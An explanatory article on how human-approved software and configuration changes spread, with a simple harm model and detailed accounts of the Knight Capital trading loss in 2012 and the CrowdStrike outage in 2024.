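# Human-approved changes that spread worldwide within minutes, and what they show about approval as a safeguard

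## What is an approved change, and how does it spread?

In computing, a change is any alteration to a system in use: new code, a new setting, a typed command or a replaced piece of equipment. Organisations that run large systems usually want a person to approve a change first, which means deciding to let it go ahead before anyone has seen its effects. Most changes do no harm, but a few have done a great deal very quickly, including three that involved no attacker. In 2012, Knight Capital, an American stock-trading firm, lost $460 million in 45 minutes. In 2021, Facebook's engineers lost the tools they needed to undo a change of their own. In 2024, one file from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers.

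Changes triggered about two-thirds of Google's outages from 2010 to 2017. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, which draws on thousands of postmortems (written accounts of a failure, its causes and the planned repairs), lists new software as the trigger for 37% of the outages, new configuration for 31% and hardware for 2%. These shares do not measure the risk of any single change, because a company that makes thousands of changes a day will trace many outages to changes even if almost every change is harmless.

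### From proposal to rollback

A hypothetical online shop runs on 10,000 servers, each of which waits up to ten seconds for an answer from the company that processes card payments. An engineer wants to cut the wait to two seconds so that customers aren't left with a frozen page. She could edit the program itself, which would be a code change. More likely, the program reads the waiting time from a separate settings file, and she edits one number there. This is a configuration change, because it alters the data that the software reads but not the software itself. If she is in a hurry, she might instead log in to the running servers and type an operator command, which takes effect at once and may leave nothing for a colleague to inspect beforehand.

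Suppose she edits the file. Automated tests run the shop's software with the new number, using a stand-in for the payment company, and they pass. A colleague looks at the old number beside the new one and approves the change. The next step is deployment, which means putting the change on the machines that serve real users.

A careful operator does this by staged rollout, releasing the change to a small share of machines first and to more only if those stay healthy. Engineers call the first group the canary, after the birds miners used to detect gas. Google's *Canarying Releases* explains that test environments differ from the live system, so some defects will get through, and a release that goes everywhere instantly takes its defects with it. In the shop's case, the stand-in answers in a tenth of a second, but the real payment company needs three seconds for cards from certain foreign banks,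 and those customers can no longer pay.

A canary of 500 servers would probably expose this, but only if someone counts failed payments on those servers and enough foreign customers use them during the trial. The Google chapter describes such limits. A trial that is too short proves little, and one run at a quiet hour will miss faults that appear only under heavy load.

Once the engineer sees the failures, she can order a rollback, which returns the system to its state before the change. Here that means putting the ten back, but rollback is often harder. *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), a guide for software makers from the American agencies CISA and the FBI and Australia's ACSC, advises checking that a rollback has worked and guarding against data loss. It separately warns about systems that cannot roll back automatically. The agencies want code and configuration to pass through the same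 phases: planning, testing, use by the maker's own staff, a canary and a controlled rollout with some form of emergency stop. These phases do not include sign-off on each change, but the agencies want senior leaders to approve, at least once a year, the playbook that governs them all.

### Four kinds of authority

The colleague who looked at the two numbers gave a second-person review, which is approval by someone other than the person making the change. The strictest common definition comes from SLSA, an industry specification for trustworthy software. At the highest level of SLSA's *Source* requirements, two trusted people must agree to every change before it enters a protected body of code, and the author may be one of them. The reviewer must be shown clearly how the change will affect the files, and must look again if the author alters anything during the review. The rule is mainly meant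 to stop one person from slipping something in alone. It covers what enters the protected code but doesn't limit how fast the result goes out to the machines.

Often no second person is involved, and an operator with the power to change a live system does so on their own authority. This is ordinary practice for on-call engineers, whom Google's *Being On-Call* describes as both making and vetting changes to live systems. Boston University's *Engineering IT Change Management* policy lets staff make an emergency change as soon as practical and document it afterwards. Approval can be direct or implicit, and when it is implicit, the operator's own judgement is the only check on the change.

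With standing approval, someone gives permission once for a whole class of changes, and each change in that class then goes out without individual sign-off. ITIL, a widely used framework for running IT services, calls these standard changes. ServiceNow's *Change types* says they skip both peer approval and the committee that rules on larger changes because they are low-risk, fairly common, tied to a set procedure and backed by a history of success. Atlassian, which sells software to IT teams, gives as examples adding memory and replacing a failing router with an identical working one. It is sensible to approve such changes in advance, but the history of success comes from earlier changes in the class. Nobody reviews the new change, which may be the first of its kind to contain something odd.

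The US government has also recently moved towards standing approval. FedRAMP, which authorises cloud services for federal agencies, used to require providers to get the government's permission before making a significant change to their own service. Its draft *RFC-0007 Significant Change Notification Standard* said that the original authorisation already covers most later changes. Under the draft, providers could make routine but significant changes without consulting their government customers, and had to consult in advance only about major changes in what the service does. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) announced the wide release of this optional process in February 2026, and said it still requires strict change management. Under this process, customers no longer approve most changes individually, and any remaining review is the provider's own.

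An automated check can also stand in for a person. SLSA's *Source* examples include a rule that only versions with passing tests can enter the protected code, and Atlassian notes that organisations may let such checks approve low-risk changes. SLSA also allows a perpetual exception from two-person review for a "trusted robot", such as Dependabot, a program that proposes updates to the outside components a project relies on. In each of these arrangements, a person approved the checker, perhaps years earlier, rather than the change itself. The two-second wait would have passed the shop's tests every time, because whoever wrote them never thought of slow banks.

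### Copying and cascading

The faulty setting can do damage by two routes. One is copying, in which the same file goes to all 10,000 servers, and each reads the new number and turns away the same foreign customers. The damage grows exactly as fast as the file spreads, so stopping the file keeps the damage from growing further.

In a cascade, one part fails and overloads or disconnects others that never received the change. Suppose each server gives up after two seconds and tries again. The payment company now gets two or three requests instead of one. It slows down, more payments pass the two-second limit, and more servers retry. Even a canary of 500 servers might start this, and the other 9,500 would then fail even though they still had the old, correct setting. The Google chapter on canaries warns that a bad canary can harm the machines it is supposed to be compared with.

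Real cascades also get in the way of repair. During a Google network outage in 2019, the remaining capacity could not carry all the traffic. According to Google Cloud's *An update on Sunday’s service disruption*, engineers detected the problem within seconds, but the congestion that was hurting customers also slowed their attempts to restore the correct configuration. Recovery can also cause a new overload. Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, discusses a Google Cloud failure in which tasks restarted together during recovery and overloaded the database they all depended on, which made the outage harder to end.

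How far a copied fault can spread depends on where it enters the system. Engineers distinguish the part of a system that serves users from the control plane, which directs and configures the rest. In the shop, the page servers serve users, and the machine that sends them all the settings file belongs to the control plane. A fault in one page server affects only that server's customers, but a fault in the sending machine affects everything it directs. A change's reach is the number of machines, users or transactions it affects.

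Two Google incidents reported within weeks of each other in 2016 show how much can depend on that machinery. The Register (2016) described one in which engineers changed a setting on a group of network switches and mistakenly applied it to switches of another type, which began dropping traffic. Automated monitoring stopped the setting from spreading further. In the other, the network-management software caught an error at once, but Fortune (2016) reported that a previously unseen bug led the safety mechanism to spread the error. Google's rented computing service went offline for 18 minutes.

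That bug was a latent fault, a defect that does no harm until a later change or event triggers it. An approver could not have found it by reading the new network setting, however carefully, because it was in other software that was already in place. Latent faults also defeat staged rollout, which relies on a fault causing visible problems while few machines have it. A latent fault causes none during the canary stage, so it reaches every machine. A later trigger can then activate it everywhere at once, however slowly it originally spread.

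Errors that stay hidden for long seem to be the minority. Bunschoten (2025), in *Linking Software Changes to Incident Reports*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft, sorted 258 of Google's public incident reports and found that 43 of 53 code defects and 33 of 44 configuration errors came to light soon after the event that caused them. The numbers are rough, because a language model labelled 208 of the reports from their wording, but they suggest that watching a change closely just after release is worthwhile.

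### A simple model of harm

A short formula separates the things an operator can try to improve:

**Expected harm per day = n × p × H**

Here n is the number of changes per day, p is the chance that a change is faulty, and H is the average harm a faulty change does. Google's *Anatomy of an Incident*, a guide by Ayelet Sachto, Adrienne Walcer and Jessie Yang, measures impact similarly, by adding the time to detect a failure to the time to repair it and then accounting for how often failures happen and how large they are. Splitting the frequency of failures into n and p makes it easier to see where approval has an effect.

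H depends on how the spread time compares with the response time. The spread time, S, runs from a change's release until it has affected everything it is going to affect. The response time, R, is how long people take to notice a fault, find its cause and stop it. Suppose M machines are within reach, the change spreads evenly, and a rollback works everywhere at once. If R is shorter than S, the fault hits M × R/S machines. Otherwise it hits all M, and a faster response can only shorten the damage unless it brings R below S.

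Thirty minutes is a fair, perhaps generous, value for R. Sachto and her co-authors report that an outage at Google lasts at least 20 to 30 minutes once a human is involved. GitLab's *Incident Metrics* sets a target average of under 30 minutes from first impact to relief.

The shop could release its two-second setting over a day or over a minute. A server-minute is one server running with the fault for one minute.

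| | Spread over 24 hours | Spread over 1 minute |
|---|---|---|
| Servers hit, 30-minute response | 208 | 10,000 |
| Server-minutes of fault | 3,125 | 295,000 |
| Servers hit, 15-minute response | 104 | 10,000 |
| Server-minutes of fault | 781 | 145,000 |

Both columns show the same wrong number with the same approval, but the fast release affects 48 times as many servers. Halving the response time halves the number of servers affected in the slow release. In the fast release, it only shortens the damage by about half, and just as many servers are affected. No person could stop the fast release within the one and a quarter seconds needed to limit it to 208 servers, the number the slow release affects.

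The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of the slow release, because a small fault is harder to notice. In an example from Google's canary chapter, a bad version that fails 20% of requests and receives 5% of the traffic produces an overall error rate of 1%, which is barely visible unless someone tracks the canary separately. If the shop took two hours to catch the slow release instead of 30 minutes, the fault would hit 833 servers, still a twelfth of the total. A cascade is a more serious exception, since it can bring down servers that the setting never reached.

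Approval acts mainly on n and p. An approver can refuse or postpone changes, which lowers n, or catch faulty ones, which lowers p. If the shop makes 200 changes a day and one in a thousand is faulty, a bad one gets out every five days on average. The expected toll is then about 42 servers a day with day-long rollouts and 2,000 with one-minute rollouts. A reviewer who catches half of all faulty changes halves both figures, which is well worth doing. But to bring the one-minute toll down to the day-long one by review alone, reviewers would have to catch about 98% of faulty changes, including ones like the slow foreign banks, which nothing on the page would lead them to suspect.

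An approver can still influence H by attaching conditions to approval, such as a staged rollout and a tested way to undo the change. These conditions limit the damage even when the approver has misjudged the change. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* makes staged rollouts a general rule for both software and configuration, except in emergencies.

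## How did Knight Capital lose $460 million in 45 minutes?

Knight Capital released its change in stages and could reverse it, but neither precaution limited the damage. On the morning of 1 August 2012, one of the firm's eight order-routing servers was still running old code, and for about 45 minutes it sent the stock market a flood of orders that no customer had placed. The fullest public account is *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), issued by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

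Knight was a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy shares from investors who want to sell and sell shares to investors who want to buy. In 2011 and 2012 it accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares.

### Old code in the order router

Many of Knight's orders went to market through SMARS, an automated router that handled at least 1% of American share trading. Another part of Knight's platform passed SMARS a customer's order, which engineers called the parent order. SMARS then sent one or more smaller orders, called child orders, to exchanges and other trading venues, depending on where it could find shares. For a customer who wanted 1,000 shares, it might buy 400 in one place and 600 in another.

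Power Peg, an old feature of the SMARS router, had a counter that added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped the child orders once the total reached the amount the customer wanted. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its live servers. In 2005, its programmers moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's sequence of steps so they could use it for another purpose. After the move, Power Peg would send child orders endlessly if switched on, but nobody retested it.

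This fault did no harm for seven years because nothing switched Power Peg on. That changed when the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) set up its Retail Liquidity Program. The exchange hoped the programme would win back trading in small investors' orders from market makers such as Knight, according to Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012). The SEC approved the programme on 3 July 2012, and it opened on 1 August.

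Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part in the retail programme. Orders for the programme would carry a flag, a yes-or-no marker that determined which code the router ran. Knight reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg, and it intended to delete the Power Peg code at the same time. A "yes" would start the retail programme on a server with the new code, but would still start Power Peg on a server without it.

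### Seven servers out of eight

Knight began the deployment on Friday 27 July, copying the new code to a few servers at a time on successive days. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and nobody at Knight noticed the omission. Other groups in the firm had written procedures for developing and deploying code, but Knight had none for SMARS, so no rule required a check.

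The SEC did not report who authorised the release, or whether anyone besides its author had read the new code. A code review would probably not have helped, because the seven servers that received the code handled the new orders correctly. The eighth server did not receive it, and to find that mistake someone had to check what was installed on all eight.

Knight released the code over several days, but this didn't help it spot the problem because the new orders began only on 1 August. Until then the forgotten server behaved just like the others, so days of trouble-free running were no evidence of how it would handle a flagged order. Sending a flagged test order to each server in turn would probably have exposed the difference. Instead, all eight servers began handling flagged orders at once in live trading, with customers' orders and the firm's own money.

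### The 97 emails

The first sign of trouble came at about 8:01 a.m., before the market opened at 9:30. Some customers had sent orders that qualified for the new programme but were for pre-market trading. As SMARS processed them, one of Knight's internal systems began sending automated emails that referred to SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". By 9:30, the system had sent 97 of these emails to a group of Knight staff.

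Nobody acted on the emails. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they arrived. Someone who did open one might not have seen the danger, since the firm had stopped using Power Peg nine years earlier and the word "disabled" sounds harmless. Still, the SEC had good reason to call the emails an opportunity to find the fault. The 89 minutes before the opening were about three times the half-hour that a competent team might need to deal with an outage, but they were useful only if somebody was reading the emails. Nobody went back to the emails after the opening either, though they would have pointed to both the router and the feature at fault.

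### Forty-five minutes of trading

When the market opened, the eighth server ran Power Peg on the flagged orders it received. Because the counter was no longer in place, the server kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled but did not pass that information to SMARS.

The faulty code processed 212 small customer orders and turned them into more than 4 million trades, roughly 19,000 per order.

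| | Total in about 45 minutes | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Executions | over 4 million | 1,500 a second |
| Shares traded | 397 million | 147,000 a second |
| Unwanted positions | $6.65 billion | $148 million a minute |
| Eventual loss | over $460 million | $10 million a minute |

Knight had bought about $3.5 billion more than it had sold in 80 stocks, and sold about $3.15 billion more than it had bought in 74 others. To get out, it had to sell the unwanted shares and buy back those it had sold, but its own orders had moved the prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume. Popper (2012), in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*, wrote that the losses seemed to have come from buying shares at inflated prices and selling them back for less. The loss was about 7% of the unwanted positions. Every minute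 of the malfunction added to the positions Knight would have to close, though it did not actually lose $10 million in each one.

People noticed the problem quickly. *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*, by Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, reports that by the third minute of trading, volume on the exchange was more than double its recent average. Some Knight employees and exchange officials sent alarmed messages to the firm's managers within minutes of the opening. A Wall Street Journal report, reproduced in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012), put the exchange's first call at about 9:35. The Journal's unnamed sources said the exchange had to call several times before it decided to shut the firm off. Noticing the problem therefore took perhaps five of the 45 minutes, and finding the cause and stopping the orders took the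 rest.

#### A monitor that needed watching

Senior staff could see the positions growing in PMON, Knight's main tool for monitoring risk. The positions were building up in the 33 Account, whose uses included temporarily holding trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. Knight had set a $2 million limit on this account. At the morning's average rate, the unwanted positions would have passed that limit in less than a second.

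Nothing happened when the positions exceeded the limit, because Knight had not connected it to any automatic control. PMON showed trades only after they had taken place, sent no automated alerts and could not block further orders. It did not display the limits, so staff had to know them already. On busy mornings, including 1 August, it ran late and gave inaccurate figures. Because the account collected positions from several sources, staff could not quickly work out where each one had come from.

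#### The rollback that spread the fault

Knight had no procedure for such an incident. It relied mainly on its technology staff, who tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. Bloomberg News' *Knight Trading Loss Linked To Dormant Software* cited two people briefed on the matter as saying that the staff looked through eight sets of software before they found the cause.

It was reasonable to suspect the new code, since the trouble had begun on the first morning it was used. In one attempt to fix the problem, the staff removed it from the seven servers where the technician had installed it correctly. Those servers had been working, but without the new code they reverted to Power Peg, and further flagged orders triggered it there too.

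Rollback is usually a sensible first response because the old version ran without trouble the day before. But Knight's old version had been safe only because no order carried the flag. Customers' orders now kept arriving with the flag, and removing the new code did not stop them. A safe rollback would also have had to turn off the flag or block the new orders. If SMARS divided orders evenly among the servers, the rollback raised the proportion of new orders going wrong from one in eight to all of them.

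The SEC did not say when the rollback happened. Silver-Greenberg and her co-authors found that trading volume on the exchange peaked at 9:58, at about six times its recent level. A rollback shortly before then would fit that peak, but the peak does not confirm the timing.

Disconnecting SMARS before looking for the fault would have been safer. Market insiders told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that trading firms typically have a simple command that halts trading at once. Knight had a similar control for one trading group, some of whose strategies shut down automatically when they breached their profit-and-loss limits. But it had no procedure for halting the SMARS router when it malfunctioned, and its technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect it from the market.

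Speed mattered even more because removing the software could not undo the trades, and Knight still owned the shares. The exchange reviewed 140 securities and cancelled trades in only six, where prices had moved at least 30% from the start of trading. The SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, said in a statement published by the law firm CMS (2012) that automatic pauses in individual stocks, which regulators had introduced after a sudden market crash in 2010, helped to limit the effect on the wider market.

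### What the market access rule required

Regulators had anticipated this kind of accident. When the SEC (2010) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, it gave the example of a faulty trading program that placed 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff took two minutes to detect the problem, the program would have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The SEC concluded that brokers needed controls that checked orders before they reached the market.

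The rule, published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to reject orders that would take the firm or a customer over a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that look erroneous because of their price or size or because they duplicate others. Brokers must review the effectiveness of these controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

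Knight had checks for erroneous orders, but most ran before orders reached SMARS, where the fault arose. The SEC suggested a control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. On 1 August, it would have compared millions of outgoing orders with 212 incoming ones. Within SMARS, Knight capped how far an order's price could differ from the market price, but the cap did not cover these 212 orders because customers had submitted them before the market opened, for the exchange's opening auction.

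#### A double-check and an automatic limit

The SEC faulted Knight for lacking a second check on the deployment and an automatic limit on its trading. Rule 15c3-5 explicitly mentions limits, but not second technicians or copying code to servers. The SEC based the deployment part of its case on the rule's general requirement for supervisory procedures "reasonably designed" to manage risk. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC, Agrees to Pay*, a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, treated the order as useful evidence of how much the SEC thought the rule covered, since the agency had issued no formal guidance.

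The SEC had grounds for wanting both, because they serve different purposes. A double-check of the deployment might have prevented the whole event, and it would have taken a technician a few minutes. Its value is easier to see in hindsight, and a second person can miss things too. It also would have worked only against this type of mistake. If all eight servers had matched but the new code had been wrong, comparing the servers would not have revealed the problem.

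An automatic limit works whatever the cause, but only after some damage. Suppose Knight had limited unmatched positions to $200 million, a hundred times what it allowed the 33 Account. At the morning's average rate, SMARS would have hit that limit after about 80 seconds. If losses had grown in proportion to positions, Knight would have lost roughly $14 million and stayed in business. In the earlier formula, the double-check lowers the chance of a faulty change, and the limit lowers the harm it does. The SEC found that the lack of adequate controls in SMARS had worsened the consequences of Knight's other shortcomings.

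Knight's case also shows that the number of machines affected can be a poor measure of a change's reach. At first the fault affected one server in eight, which would be a fairly contained failure at the online shop, but nothing limited how much that server could buy and sell. When one machine can do unlimited damage, the operator needs a limit on what each machine can do as well as a staged rollout.

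#### The chief executive's certificate

People at Knight had approved the firm's controls several times before the accident. In March 2012, the chief executive signed the annual certificate that the rule required. He certified that Knight had "processes" in place to comply, when he should have certified that its controls and procedures did comply. The SEC accepted that this was an unintentional drafting error and that he had believed the certificate was correct, but it still counted the certificate as a violation. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar error, and none of them seems to have noticed it.

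The reviews that led up to the certificate were a larger weakness than its wording, and better wording would not have stopped the trading on 1 August. In its initial assessment, Knight largely listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or that PMON could not block an order. In later reviews, which senior business staff had to approve, Knight did not consider whether it needed controls over deploying code or over old code left on its servers. The signatures therefore covered only the controls Knight already had.

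Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using data from a weekend disaster-recovery test after trading began on Monday. The firm restricted the hours of the system involved, changed one of its controls and added an item to a checklist. It did not consider whether other systems might send erroneous orders for other reasons.

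Knight agreed to pay $12 million, about 2.6% of its trading loss, for violating the market access rule and separate rules on selling borrowed shares. It also had to hire an independent consultant to examine how it developed and deployed software and controlled its risks. The SEC (2013) announced the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

### What became of the firm

On 2 August 2012, Knight Capital Group (2012) estimated its loss at about $440 million and blamed the installation of trading software. Its annual report for 2012, *Form 10-K*, gives the final trading loss as $457.6 million, or $468.1 million with related legal and professional costs. The first estimate exceeded the firm's revenue of $289 million for the previous quarter.

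Knight's shares closed at $10.33 on the day before the accident and at $2.58 two days later. In *Exhibit 99.1* to one of the firm's filings that August, its auditor wrote that the loss raised substantial doubt about whether Knight could continue in business.

A group of investors rescued the firm on 6 August with $400 million. In return they received stock convertible into 73% of the company, which in effect gave them control, according to Associated Press' *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (2012). Knight also brought in IBM to review its processes and reshuffled its executives and risk managers, WatersTechnology's *Algo Error Damage Apparent as Knight Releases Q3 Results* reported.

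Getco, an automated trading firm and one of the rescuers, agreed in December 2012 to merge with Knight. The two became KCG Holdings on 1 July 2013, three months before the SEC imposed its penalty. Virtu Financial, another electronic trading firm, bought KCG in July 2017 for about $1.4 billion (Virtu Financial, 2017).

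## How did one CrowdStrike file crash 8.5 million computers?

At 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a new data file to Windows computers that ran its security software. The file triggered a fault that had been in the software for nearly five months, and the computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later, but this did not fix the computers that had already crashed.

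Most public information about the fault comes from CrowdStrike. The fullest account is its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis*, published on 6 August 2024, a week after shareholders first sued the company over the outage. The report includes a readout of a crashed computer's memory, so outside engineers can check the central explanation.

### A sensor in the kernel

CrowdStrike's Falcon product protects business computers from attack. Customers install a program called the sensor on each computer. The sensor monitors what other programs do, such as starting processes or changing files, and can block any that look malicious.

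Part of the sensor runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and running programs. From there the sensor can see and stop activity anywhere on the machine. CrowdStrike loads this part early in start-up because some malware launches before ordinary programs do. But mistakes in the kernel are much more serious. If a word processor tries to read memory that doesn't exist, Windows closes it, but if kernel code does the same, Windows halts the whole computer and shows a blue error screen.

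CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updates its customers' protection. The first is a new version of the sensor program. CrowdStrike runs automated and manual tests on each version, then releases it in stages to its own staff, to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers can take the newest version or stay one or two versions behind.

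The second is Rapid Response Content, data that tells an existing sensor what behaviour to look for. CrowdStrike sends it straight to the sensors in "channel files" so that customers are protected soon after attackers try something new. It does this several times a day, according to its *Technical Details* (2024). In July 2024, CrowdStrike did not release these files in stages, and customers could not choose when to receive them. A cautious customer that stayed two versions behind on the sensor program still got each new file at the same time as everyone else.

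CrowdStrike also put each new sensor version through Microsoft's certification tests for Windows. Those tests used the channel files current at the time, so they could not cover a file that CrowdStrike wrote months later.

### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

In sensor version 7.11, released on 28 February 2024, CrowdStrike added a way to detect attacks that misuse named pipes, the channels through which Windows programs pass data to one another. Its engineers wrote the detection rules by filling in a template. Each field could hold a pattern for the sensor to compare with one piece of information about what was happening on the computer. The template's definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare them with.

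A rule could still work if its 21st field held a wildcard, a pattern that accepts anything, because the sensor then didn't need to read the missing value. CrowdStrike's testers had used a wildcard in that field for all 12 of their automated test cases. A stress test on 5 March, which used a rule designed to match any possible value, also passed. CrowdStrike released its first real rule that day and three more in April, and all four worked as expected.

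A program called the Content Validator checked each new file before release. It compared the rules with the template's definition, which listed 21 fields, so it accepted a rule that used all 21. It did not check how many values the sensor would supply. CrowdStrike had several layers of testing, but none could catch this error, because the tests never really used the 21st field and the validator relied on the same wrong number as the people who wrote the rules.

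On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules to catch named pipes that attackers had recently begun using to control hijacked computers. One had a real pattern in the 21st field, so the sensor now needed a 21st value to compare it with.

The sensor kept the locations of its values in a list of 20 memory addresses. To find the 21st value, it read the position after the end of the list, which held unrelated data, and treated that data as an address. The code checked that the address wasn't blank, but the address didn't point to valid memory, so trying to read from it crashed Windows. Programmers call this an out-of-bounds read. The usual protection is to check the length of the list first, which the sensor didn't do here.

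The computer crashed the next time Windows notified the sensor of activity involving a named pipe. Ordinary programs use named pipes constantly, so a computer could crash without being under attack.

The missing value was a latent fault, so CrowdStrike's staged release of sensor 7.11 did not reveal it. CrowdStrike trusted the whole template partly because four rules had worked, but their success showed only that the first 20 fields worked.

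### Seventy-eight minutes

CrowdStrike sent out the file at 04:09 UTC and reversed the change at 05:27. Only computers that ran Windows with sensor version 7.11 or later and were online at some point between those times were at risk. The file went out just after midnight in New York and in the early afternoon in Sydney, so many American office computers were probably off.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), published the next day, estimated that the file had affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The estimate was based on crash reports that customers shared with Microsoft, and the company later acknowledged that it was almost certainly too low, according to Vumetric's *Post-CrowdStrike, Microsoft to discourage use of kernel drivers by security tools* (2024). The small percentage also understates the damage, because CrowdStrike's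 customers include many businesses that run critical services.

Based on Microsoft's estimate, an average of about 109,000 computers per minute received the bad file over the 78 minutes. CrowdStrike's reviews do not give minute-by-minute figures, so most of the computers may have received it in the first few minutes. The reviews also do not include when staff first noticed the crashes, so it is unclear how long they spent finding the cause. If most computers did receive the file in the first few minutes, a much faster response would have protected few computers.

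A slower release would have helped far more. If CrowdStrike had spread the file evenly over 24 hours and still taken 78 minutes to stop it, about 460,000 of those 8.5 million computers would have received it. A staged release might have reached even fewer, since mass crashes are hard to miss if someone is watching the first group. The monitoring would have to look for sensors that stop reporting, because a crashed computer can't report the crash.

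### Why withdrawing the file did not repair the computers

The reversal protected computers that had not yet received the file. On the others, the sensor had already saved it to disk. When one of these computers restarted, Windows loaded the sensor early in start-up, the sensor read the file, and Windows could crash again before the sensor downloaded the corrected version. Administrators could not fix this with their usual remote management tools, because those tools need a running operating system.

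The standard repair was to start the computer in a recovery mode that did not load the sensor, delete the file and restart. Technicians generally had to do this one machine at a time, often in person. Microsoft published instructions and scripts, and CrowdStrike helped it develop a faster method for computers in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft (2024) later released a recovery tool and reported that more than 5,000 of its support engineers were working on the problem around the clock.

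By 5 p.m. Pacific time on 29 July, the number of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before the update. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so this was close to a full recovery. But the count includes sensors on computers that never crashed, so the share of crashed computers back in service could have been lower than 99%.

The simple model of harm above assumed that a rollback fixes every computer at once. CrowdStrike's rollback only stopped new crashes, and the computers already affected stayed down until somebody reached them. Each extra computer that received the file therefore added hours or days of lost use and more work for a technician.

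### Who signed off on the file?

CrowdStrike said in its preliminary review that it released the file based on the March test of the template, trust in the Content Validator and the success of earlier rules. Its published reviews do not identify who made the decision. Detection engineers write these rules, so a person presumably wrote the two new ones, but CrowdStrike does not say whether a second person looked at them.

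The stated grounds for releasing the file were the track record of that whole class of changes and the file's passing an automated check. They included no mention of anyone judging this particular file. CrowdStrike also described the release as part of "regular operations". The most likely arrangement is therefore a standing approval combined with an automated check, though the reviews do not establish it.

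The customers' permission was also a kind of standing approval. In its dispute with Delta Air Lines, CrowdStrike maintains that a subscription agreement authorised it to access and update the airline's systems, according to ch-aviation's *US court allows Delta to pursue lawsuit over cyber outage*. Delta says CrowdStrike installed the file without its knowledge or consent. Both accounts could be describing the same events, since a customer can agree to updates in general without knowing about a particular one.

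### What the outage cost

Of the companies that have publicly estimated their losses, Delta has reported the largest. The airline cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, disrupting travel for 1.4 million passengers. It estimates that it lost $550 million through missed revenue and extra expenses and saved $50 million on fuel, the Australian outlet 2LT reported. The net loss was $500 million, or about $71,000 per cancelled flight.

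This is Delta's own estimate as the claimant, and it attributes the whole disruption to CrowdStrike. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame the length of the disruption on Delta's outdated technology and on its refusing offers of help. Their argument is reasonable for the later days, because Delta was by far the worst affected American airline even though others had received the same file. It is weaker for the first day, when even an airline with modern technology would have had crashed computers to repair.

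According to *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in CrowdStrike's annual report, the incident cost the company $60.1 million in the year to January 2025 and $117.7 million in the following year, after insurance. It reported another $18.1 million for the next quarter, bringing the total to about $196 million by the end of April 2026. This total, which does not measure customers' losses, includes legal and professional fees, and the company expects significant further expenses.

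Insurers also bore some of the losses. United Airlines is suing one insurer, Homesite, for refusing to pay its $5 million share of the airline's claim, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026). United says its seven other insurers paid. Adding insurers' payments to an airline's own losses would count the same money twice. The company figures also leave out most of the affected organisations, so adding them up would not give a worldwide total.

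### The Delta lawsuit

Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court on 25 October 2024. CrowdStrike filed its own suit the same day, blaming Delta's negligence for the excessive number of cancellations and delays, the trade magazine Security Management reported.

On 16 May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed much of Delta's case to continue, including the claims that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent and accessed Delta's computers without authorisation, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). She narrowed the fraud claim, and Delta had already withdrawn its claims under product liability law and Georgia's fair business practices act. The headline of Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* overstates Delta's losses, since the central negligence claim survived.

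At this stage, the judge decided only whether Delta's allegations would support a legal claim if they proved true, not whether CrowdStrike was at fault. Delta argues that testing the update on a single computer would have exposed the error, according to the ruling as quoted in AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*. CrowdStrike's own technical account makes this very plausible. A test computer with a recent sensor would probably have crashed as soon as a program used a named pipe, because the fault did not depend on heavy load or a rare combination of equipment.

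In its claim of unauthorised access, Delta alleges that CrowdStrike secretly changed how it delivered updates in order to avoid regulatory scrutiny. The judge thought this and other allegations were enough for the claim to proceed despite the subscription agreement. If the case reaches a verdict, the court may have to decide whether a customer's standing approval for updates covers those sent by a route the customer did not know about.

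Delta and CrowdStrike also dispute the amount at stake. CrowdStrike argues that the contract and Georgia law limit any damages. Its lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, has predicted that Delta will lose the case or receive a few million dollars, around 1% of what the airline says it lost.

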